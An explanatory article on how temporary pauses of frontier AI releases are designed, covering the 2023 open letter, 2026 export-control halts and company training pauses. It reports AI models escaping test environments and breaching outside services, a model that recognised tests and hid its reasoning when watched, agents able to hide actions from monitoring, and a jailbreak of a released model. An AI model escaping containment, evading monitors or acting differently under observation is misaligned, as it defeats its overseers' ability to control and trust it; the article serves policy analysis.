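# Designing a temporary pause on frontier AI releases: what it covers, how it ends and whom it exempts

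## What a temporary pause is and what it is for

A temporary pause on frontier AI releases is a rule, order or company decision that withholds powerful AI models from users for a limited time. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability that any developer has reached. Only a few companies build such models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett from the Centre for the Governance of AI, uses a slightly narrower definition, in which the model must also differ from others in scale, design or mix of abilities, because researchers understand unfamiliar models less well. Calls for a pause reached a wide public in 2023, and in 2026 a government order and several company decisions halted releases.

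A frontier model passes through several stages before the public can use it. In pretraining, the developer trains the model on a large dataset to give it its basic abilities. This is the most expensive and slowest stage, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The developer then fine-tunes the model, training it further to shape how it behaves, often with people rating its answers. It also tests the model and uses it in-house (internal deployment), including to help build the next model. A limited release then opens the model to chosen customers or testers, and a general release opens it to everybody else. A developer that offers the model as an online service can still restrict access later, but one that publishes the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for download cannot get the copies back. This is why Alaga and Schuett want developers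 to keep frontier weights private.

A pause on releases covers only the last two stages unless its terms explicitly include the earlier ones. A model can do damage without reaching a customer. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes how two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment in July 2026 and breached the production systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. One of the two was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a pause on releases would not have applied to it.

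### Pauses, licences, recalls and bans

A pause temporarily stops a defined activity, usually for a whole class of models, with the expectation from the start that the activity will resume. People often confuse pauses with three other instruments that also keep models from users. Licensing has no end date and requires developers to apply for approval before each release. A recall withdraws one product that is already on the market. A permanent ban has no end date and no approval process.

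An American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, combines a ban, a pause, a licence and a power close to a recall. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes the first three. The bill would ban artificial superintelligence, meaning a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would pause development of the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has set safety rules. Advanced systems would then need a licence, in the form of federal approval before deployment. The department could also order dangerous systems disconnected from the internet, modified or made inoperative, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful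 AI in the US*.

The bill is far from becoming law. Both versions went to committee, and The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* contrasts them with President Trump's Executive Order 14409, which rules out mandatory licensing before new models are released.

In practice these instruments overlap. A pause becomes a licence if it ends only when an agency approves each model individually, and it works as a ban if it ends on a condition that nobody can meet. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, falls between a pause and a ban. It calls for a "prohibition" on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely, and strong public support. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter lists the same statement under "moratorium".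 Both labels are defensible, because the statement gives no way to measure consensus or support.

### Four uses for the time

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that the question about slowing AI was always what anyone would do with the extra time. Proposals for a pause include four main uses for it: testing a model, strengthening defences against its misuse, writing rules, and negotiating with rivals. Each use calls for a pause with a different scope and a different way of ending.

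Testing is the purpose that Alaga and Schuett have worked out in most detail. In their scheme, a developer runs dangerous capabilities evaluations, which test whether a model can, for example, find software vulnerabilities or help to develop a biological weapon. If the model fails, the developer stops training and fine-tuning it, does not deploy it, and treats similar models the same way. It also restricts access to similar models already in use and withholds related research. Other developers learn of the result and stop comparable work. The first developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and tries to make it safer, and work resumes only once tests show that the model meets set safety thresholds. The pause therefore covers few models but many activities. Alaga and Schuett leave open where the thresholds should lie and what makes two models "similar". These are large gaps, because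 without those definitions nobody can say when the pause starts or how far it reaches.

A pause meant to defend against misuse needs to halt general release, and above all the publication of weights, because the danger comes from what outsiders would do with the model. Training can continue. A limited release may even help, because people who repair software can use the model to find security holes before attackers do. A fixed end date is also easier to justify for this kind of pause than for others, because each extra week of repairs helps even if the work is unfinished. However, the next model may arrive before the defences against the last one are ready. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by thezvi, quotes Micah Carroll of OpenAI, who expects models that markedly raise the stakes of misuse every couple of weeks and worries that protective work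 will fall behind.

Rules apply to classes of models, so a pause meant to allow time for writing them has to cover every developer in the class. It ends when the rules take effect, so developers have no control over its length. A company with an excellent safety record waits as long as a careless one, and both wait longer if the agency is slow. The Sanders–Casar bill proposes this kind of pause. So does the simplest option in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It treats a pause as a stopgap until the government has measures under which training can resume. During such a pause, companies might have to spend all their computing power on serving outside customers. This is nearly the reverse of a release pause, because companies keep selling existing products but stop working on better ones.

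A pause meant to support negotiation has to meet the strictest requirements. A rival company or country worries about what a developer can build, and a stop on releases doesn't show that and may even hide progress. To reassure a rival, a pause must therefore cover training and internal use, and outsiders must be able to check it. It would naturally end when the parties reach an agreement or the talks collapse. One expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks such a deal could be harder to reach than the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. The usual objection to stopping first is that an American pause hands the lead to China. The AI Futures Project replies that it would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to steal or to train their own models on. That reply holds only to the extent that Chinese progress depends on American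 models.

### The open letter of March 2023

The best-known call for a pause had several of these purposes. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March that has since gathered more than 31,000 signatures, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, subject to outside audit. Meanwhile, developers would work with policymakers on new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm and public funding of safety research.

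The signatories asked for a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, so GPT-4 itself and everything else on the market could stay there. They did not say how to measure "more powerful", and Fortune (2023) pointed out at the time that the text did not explain how anyone would verify the pause. The text also contained no agreed test for resuming. The signatories wrote that developers should build powerful systems only once "we are confident" that the effects will be good and the risks manageable, but they did not say who "we" were or what evidence would be enough.

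Nine days later, Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) filled in some of this. It suggested the amount of computation in a training run as a stand-in for power, and conceded that the governance work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". To the worry about other countries, it answered that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. By the institute's own account, then, a pause short enough to be safe against rivals was too short for writing the rules. The argument about rivals also looks weaker now. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported that when Anthropic postponed a training run in November 2026, Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

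No leading developer announced a pause in response, and no government imposed one. The institute could point to smaller effects. In the same week, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases, and UNESCO urged governments to adopt a global framework for AI ethics. Alaga and Schuett published their scheme at the end of September 2023, about when a six-month pause would have ended. It links a pause to tests for dangerous capabilities, which they noted the calls for a moratorium had not done. Three years on, Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones of the time. He objects to the date more than to the idea, and now thinks an extra year or two would be worthwhile.

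Anyone who drafts a pause has to settle five things: which activities stop, which models the pause covers, how long it lasts, how it ends, and whom it exempts. The 2023 letter clearly specifies the activity (training) and roughly specifies the models (those above GPT-4). It sets a minimum length but no maximum, and says almost nothing about how the pause would end. It names no exemptions, but its GPT-4 threshold exempted almost every developer in the world in practice.

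### From pausing to pacing

By 2026 many people inside the companies wanted the means to slow down later, which the 2023 letter had not offered. On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,224 soon after. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the text. The statement's only request is that the US government support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development. The AI Futures Project defines pacing as moderating when AI systems above a given level of capability are created.

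The signatories want the option of a pause, with a neutral party to confirm that every company is keeping to it, because a company that slows down alone loses ground to less cautious competitors. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". It is uncertain how widely the statement's views are shared. A tally that thezvi reproduces, based on LinkedIn headcounts, puts the signatories at about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's, though many of them are senior. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, thought the wording far too soft for the danger.

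### Who wants what

At the end of 2026, most of the people who want an actual pause are outside the AI companies. Sanders plans to reintroduce his bill when the new Congress meets in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause on frontier training at a panel in November. *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) reports that another panelist, the neurotechnology entrepreneur Max Hodak, objected that a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state" to enforce. His objection applies much more to training, which happens out of sight, than to releases, which are public.

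The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI want slower progress without a general stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes that careful developers can build AI safely. Yet the same essay asks Congress to empower the government to halt development of advanced systems temporarily, and it reports that Anthropic postponed a training run. Both are pauses in the ordinary sense, but he objects to a stop for the whole field. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI would instead limit how far AI systems may exceed people in capability. Under their plan, described in Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, a developer must have safeguards in place before its systems cross each successive threshold.

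Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wants neither. In August he said that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control, but by September he put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero (Dina, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, 2026). In December he told Congress that America "must win the global AI competition" (Los Angeles Times, *The AI backlash has arrived. Silicon Valley refuses to blink*, 2026). President Trump has also resisted calls for more oversight, although two Anthropic models went offline for several weeks that summer under his administration's export controls.

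## Release halts in 2026: a government order and company decisions

In June 2026 the US government forced one company's newest models off the market and asked a second company to delay a launch. Later in the year OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted their own training. None of these halts was based on a law written for the purpose. The government used its export rules and the companies used their own judgement, so they all improvised the terms.

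### The order of 2 June

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a voluntary review of powerful models before release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critical account from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, traces the order to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities.

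The review covers only cyber capabilities. Trump gave agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmarking process and let the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model in development would qualify. It can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and can choose those partners with the government. The 30 days run only until the release to partners, so the public may wait longer. The order states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

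### Fable 5 and Mythos 5 go offline

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June, a week after the order. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of what followed.

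Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

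*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic shut off both models for everyone late that evening because it could not check nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Greenberg Traurig warns business customers that even companies whose American staff raised no export question could lose service. The problem also affected software that sent requests to the models automatically. Spencer Fane notes that the eighteen-day outage was longer than the brief ones for which contracts usually provide credits, but shorter than those that might justify ending a contract.

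Anthropic objected from the start, complaining in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the danger and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. It later tested other models on the same tasks. Several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had a stake in these results, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, and the government did not set out its evidence in its letter.

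### The legal power

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that requires one company to get a licence for a particular export. He relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

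Both were legally questionable. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, describes the department's claim to control access to a model as novel. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of software is not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give it power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it had none. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the worry about foreign military intelligence a factual basis, but it finds no precedent for extending that worry to every foreigner.

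The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the meaning of "export" in more detail. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But someone who types a question into Fable 5 sees only the answer, not the weights or source code. Commerce could reply that a rival can train its own model on the answers to a huge number of questions, a technique known as distillation. The essay counters that the rule on releases within the United States already excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from it.

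No court settled the matter before the government withdrew the order. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, had sued a week earlier, on 23 June, and its case was still pending. Members of the House had already questioned the new use of export controls in a *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) from Rep. Liccardo's office. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau that administers the controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

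### How the halt ended

The order had no end date and no test for lifting it, so it ended by negotiation. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that the restrictions on Fable 5 did not change. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first. This is understandable because its approved users were few and known, and they included American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure.

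Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. The halt lasted between two and three weeks. Bove (2026) rounds it to two weeks in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, and Sobhan (2026) to about three in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. It had also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocks more harmless coding requests. It offered designated government partners earlier access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so that they could test the models and their safeguards.

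It is hard to tell which of these concessions got the order lifted. Anthropic says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the repair can hardly have been the only reason for lifting the order, and the promises probably mattered a good deal.

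Spencer Fane points out that the exact terms of those promises remain undisclosed. Lutnick reserved the right to reinstate the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. He gave no criteria for this decision and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Anthropic could offer its models again, but neither it nor any other developer learned what would trigger another halt.

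### OpenAI's limited preview

OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's partial exemption, it launched the model as a preview for a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" and said that the government had requested it. OpenAI accepted the arrangement as a short-term step but, according to Axios, called the government's reviews unsustainable.

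The Center for American Progress cites a report of 8 July that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch. General release therefore waited about 12 days for approval, although no formal order required the delay. The government was already deciding who could use a model, even though the benchmarks for determining which models needed review were not due until August.

### OpenAI's own pauses

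OpenAI's August pause followed the July incident in which its models broke out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face. The models also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and checked each type of work before letting it restart. On 7 August it concluded that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached "Critical" cyber capability, a danger level in OpenAI's safety framework.

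OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for deployment. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model improves by earning rewards for good results. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, and tbreak explained that customers could still use existing models because the pause applied only to training.

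Some of OpenAI's conditions for resuming work were more precise than others. Work involving Astra could restart once OpenAI had moved it to an environment more isolated from the internet and from other internal systems. Safety and alignment research had priority. The company also required automated monitoring of training and testing that involved tools. Staff who receive the most urgent kind of alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI said monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent of the computing power used by the monitored activity. Before resuming its largest run, OpenAI wanted to validate its safeguards and gather "more evidence of alignment", but it did not say how much evidence would be enough.

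About a month later, a research model also got out, using a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, a 23 October post quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, says that reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. That puts the start at about 20 September.

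OpenAI spent part of this time testing its own defences by setting teams of AI agents to break out of the research environment. The agents found software flaws and misconfigurations that let them escape and reach the live internet, including a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool. OpenAI fixed what they found, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed. The test was whether an agent could get out, so nobody had to take "more evidence of alignment" on trust. Still, OpenAI chose the attackers and decided when the repairs were good enough. The September escape also suggests that either the August conditions were too weak or the company had not finished meeting them.

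### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next-generation model by at least six weeks. He said that no incident had prompted the pause. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, makes clear that the company postponed pretraining, which delays the release as a result. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, describes the pause as a hold on release.

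Anthropic wanted the time to make the model's weights harder to steal and to improve its alignment, meaning how well the model follows its users' intentions and human values. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. It may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, but it has not said what would satisfy it. Amodei also announced a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to help build the next one, and proposed a longer wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for the industry.

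| Halt | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Condition for ending it | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12–30 June (18 days) | Amazon's report of a way round Fable 5's safeguards | Access for foreign nationals by order, for everyone in practice | Anthropic's other models | None at the outset; a new classifier and promises by the end | Commerce Secretary |
| GPT-5.6, 26 June to about 8 July (12 days) | Government request | General release | Preview for selected partners | None published | US government |
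| OpenAI, disclosed 18 August (two weeks, longer for the largest run) | Hugging Face breach; signs of Critical cyber capability | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment | Smaller runs, evaluations, service to customers | Stronger isolation and monitoring; more evidence of alignment | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, about 20 September to 1 October (11 days) | A research model reached the internet | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | Security testing with AI agents | Repair of the flaws that testing found | OpenAI |
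| Anthropic, announced 30 November (at least six weeks) | No incident, according to Amodei | Pretraining of the next model | Safety and security work | Satisfactory progress by January | Anthropic |

### Can outsiders check a company's pause?

Gina Neff, who directs the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at Cambridge, called OpenAI's August announcement "safety by press release", tbreak reported. She asked whether voluntary safeguards work without government oversight.

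The wording of that pause supports her point. It applied to the latest models "intended for deployment", and only OpenAI knew which models those were. It would not have covered the research prototype involved in the Hugging Face breach, although other new controls applied more widely. The "largest planned" run is just as hard for outsiders to identify. In another post, OpenAI acknowledged that the pause "did not halt all research".

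Timing makes the companies' claims even harder to check. OpenAI described its two-week pause in the past tense, so the pause had apparently ended by the time it was announced. In October the company announced that training had resumed three weeks earlier. Anthropic postponed the start of a run, but outsiders could not confirm the original date. A company short of chips or staff could announce the same delay and call it caution. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this, but its statement alone isn't enough to rule it out.

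Voluntary pauses do have defenders. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, was "very happy to see" the August announcement, though he added that details and follow-through matter. Defenders can also point out that OpenAI reported great cost and delays to its research, and that a company has little reason to invent a setback its rivals could exploit. But investors may not see a pause as a setback. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened after its announcement. One morning's trading in a newly listed company is limited evidence, but it weakens the argument that a pause must be sincere because it is expensive.

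Giving outside reviewers access is a better answer. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, conducted a pilot review at OpenAI earlier in 2026. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reports that the two organisations had not verified the fixes. The review showed that outsiders with access can find real problems, but that access for one review does not let them confirm what happens afterwards.

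Amodei wants evaluators embedded in AI companies, with access much like an employee's, and says that Anthropic has begun working with some. These evaluators could see whether a training run had started. Whether that would satisfy critics such as Neff depends on the evaluators' freedom to publish what they see, even when it embarrasses the company. Without that freedom, the public would still be relying on the company's account.

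The problem is much smaller for releases. Anyone with an account could see that Fable 5 was no longer available, although outsiders would not know what the company was doing with it internally.

### Licensing without rules

The Center for American Progress argues that the government's actions in June created what amounted to a licensing system. Officials decided what standards a model had to meet, who could use it early and when the public could have it, without explicit authority from Congress. The Center argues that OpenAI's consent to the GPT-5.6 preview meant little because the company had just seen the government shut down a competitor's models. Spencer Fane similarly concludes that orders backed by criminal penalties make a voluntary framework coercive in practice.

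For Fable 5, "licensing" is almost literally correct. The letter of 12 June required a licence, although the effect was closer to a recall because the model was already on the market. The requirement lacked the predictability of an ordinary licence, for which a developer can read the criteria beforehand and challenge a refusal. Anthropic could read neither the evidence nor the test it had to pass, and other developers could not tell whether the same standard applied to them. Anthropic argued that if it did, a single narrow way round the safeguards would be enough to halt almost every new frontier model.

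Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress describes hypothetical cases in which a president secretly gives one political party early access to a model before an election, or holds back a company's release while a competitor he has invested in goes ahead. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over the company's designation as a supply-chain risk, but nobody has shown that the Fable 5 order was retaliation. Published reasons would make that suspicion easier to test. Yet when the administration completed its voluntary framework in early August, it reportedly declined to publish it.

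The main argument for the government is that it had to act quickly. If a model can help attackers break into banks or power grids, officials cannot spend months consulting on a rule while the model stays online. Mayer Brown describes the letters and negotiations as the tools Commerce had available, and notes that they do not prevent more tailored controls later. Both halts were also short. Critics accept part of this argument. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe deployments.

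The disagreement is therefore more about the conditions attached to an emergency power than about whether the government should have one. Urgency can justify acting before a hearing, but it does not explain why the terms stayed secret once the models were back online. The Center for American Progress proposes that Congress grant a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Bills to create such a power are already before Congress. The Commerce Department could take a more modest step without waiting for them. Mayer Brown suggests that it could identify the technical features that worry it and publish them as a control in an existing holding category of the export rules. Developers would then know before a launch whether their model was likely to be stopped.

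## Which activities to stop: release, internal use or training

The government's halts in 2026 kept finished models from users, while the companies' own pauses mostly interrupted training. Which activity a pause should stop depends on whether a model causes harm after outsiders get access to it or while it is still inside the company.

### The case for stopping only releases

The argument for a release pause is that criminals cannot misuse a model they cannot reach. Outsiders can see whether a company has put a new model on sale, so the rule needs few inspectors. Research can continue, including research on how to make the held-back model safe. Customers lose little, because they keep the models they already have.

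In June, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block or reverse the release of models that failed mandatory safety tests, according to Turan (2026) in *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*. By November, he also wanted companies to assess the risks before training a frontier model or deploying it internally, and regulators to be able to block either step, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

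Competition with China is another argument for the narrower rule, because Chinese developers learn a good deal from American models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the Chinese lag at about seven months, judged by public releases, and cites an estimate that training on American models' answers saves Chinese companies about six and a half months. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, their Chinese rivals would wait about six months longer for new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on American computing power or research methods would shrink the lead, though probably not eliminate it.

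A release pause does not stop spying, however, or prevent researchers from discussing their work at parties. A pause is also less useful if American companies can block the copying of their models by other means, and Anthropic believes that its newest defences have cut the data that copiers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. ChinaTalk does not count a release delay as pacing, because the models inside the companies keep improving.

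### What can go wrong before release

During a release pause, the model's weights are still on the developer's computers, and anyone who steals them can run the model without an account or any of the developer's safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes containment measures, which keep a model from being stolen or escaping, from deployment measures, which keep its users from misusing it. A release pause is an extreme deployment measure and does nothing to improve containment.

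The danger of theft looks real, though its size is uncertain. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from able to keep out a hostile state. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, finds it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is already stealing model weights, though this is not established. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems in 2026, and Amodei considers that number typical of what AI tools are uncovering across the industry. The count does not show how many of those flaws a thief could have used. But if someone stole a model during a release pause, the thief would have it while most of the people who defend banks and hospitals would not.

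A model can cause harm without being released. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face from inside a test environment. A model that helps build its successor could also pass on a hidden fault or, in the worst case, deliberately shape the next model to share its aims. A release pause does not stop companies from using AI to improve their models. Evaluators at METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*.

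A pause that covers only releases widens the gap between what a company has and what the public knows about. ChinaTalk notes that OpenAI and Anthropic often hold their most capable models internally for months, and adds two months to its estimate of the American lead for this reason. Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026. If work inside a company now runs at twice its old speed, six months without releases could hide as much progress as used to take a year. Schools, employers and governments would spend those months preparing for models less capable than the ones companies already had.

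The promise that research can continue is worth less if that research cannot determine whether the model is safe. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, reports that OpenAI's Astra could tell it was being tested in about half of its safety tests, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it they were reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe. More weeks of the same tests would have helped little.

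A release pause lasting several years would plausibly slow development, because releases bring in money that pays for training. A pause of a few weeks probably wouldn't, because existing models would keep selling and the computing power set aside for serving the new model would become available for research. A short pause could even speed up work inside the company.

The best-supported premise is that releases are visible, since a company can train a model in secret but cannot secretly sell it to the public. The companies' own safety policies do not make up for the difficulty of detecting training. When Stelling and colleagues scored 12 of them against standards from other high-risk industries, the median score was 18 per cent, and most used phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish such a policy, including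 for internal deployment, and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation. The state can therefore enforce commitments about what happens inside the companies, but only those the companies chose to write.

### Waiting before a model helps build the next one

A waiting period would restrict internal use, which a release pause does not cover. Amodei proposes waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to help improve future models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait considerably. The proposal targets full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly build their own successors without people intervening or understanding what happens.

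Anthropic's voluntary pause lasts 14 days from when the company finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, the company will not use the model for research meant to make later models more capable, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt, and researchers can keep using older models.

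The AI Futures Project has suggested a much stricter rule of the same type, under which companies could use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would then probably get a model before the company's own researchers could use it to build another, which reverses the usual order. A release pause, by contrast, would let researchers use models that the public can't. The nine-month rule would also delay the development of a model skilled enough to sabotage AI research without anyone noticing.

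Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, uses the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how much the waits would delay two milestones. The first is AI that can do the work of the best human AI researchers, which fully automates the field. The second is AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work. In the model, a wait of 60 to 90 days delays the first milestone by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait delays them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. The delay is roughly the length of one wait at the first milestone and up to twice that at the second, because each new generation of models has to wait again.

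These are medians of wide distributions, and Lifland calls one of the assumptions generous. In the model, the rule for the longer wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement. Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so a company that improved its model in small steps might seldom have to wait. The forecasts also come from a group that expects AI to speed up AI research a great deal. If it doesn't, there will be less progress to delay, and the waits will delay it very little.

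Limiting computing power may have a stronger effect. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* estimates that cutting a company's research computing power to a tenth would make the rapid phase of progress about six times slower, with an 80 per cent range of 3.5 to 8 times. This is also a forecast, from a different model, and such a cut is far harsher than a two-week wait.

To enforce the rule, somebody has to decide whether a model's work counts as capabilities research, which is hard to tell from outside. Much work improves both safety and capabilities, such as a better method for checking a model's answers. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that Anthropic draws this line for itself. The AI Futures Project would like exemptions for testing, safety research and monitoring, but would give them up if companies abused them. A rule would also need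 to settle whether a company may train an older model on the new model's answers during the wait. If it may, the company can use much of the new model's skill internally, through the older model, before the wait ends.

### Delaying pretraining

Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run from November 2026 to January 2027, which stops one expensive stage of development. Lifland estimates that this delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the model understates the effect slightly. The delay is probably this short because researchers could still improve their methods and train existing models further, so the postponed run would start from a better position.

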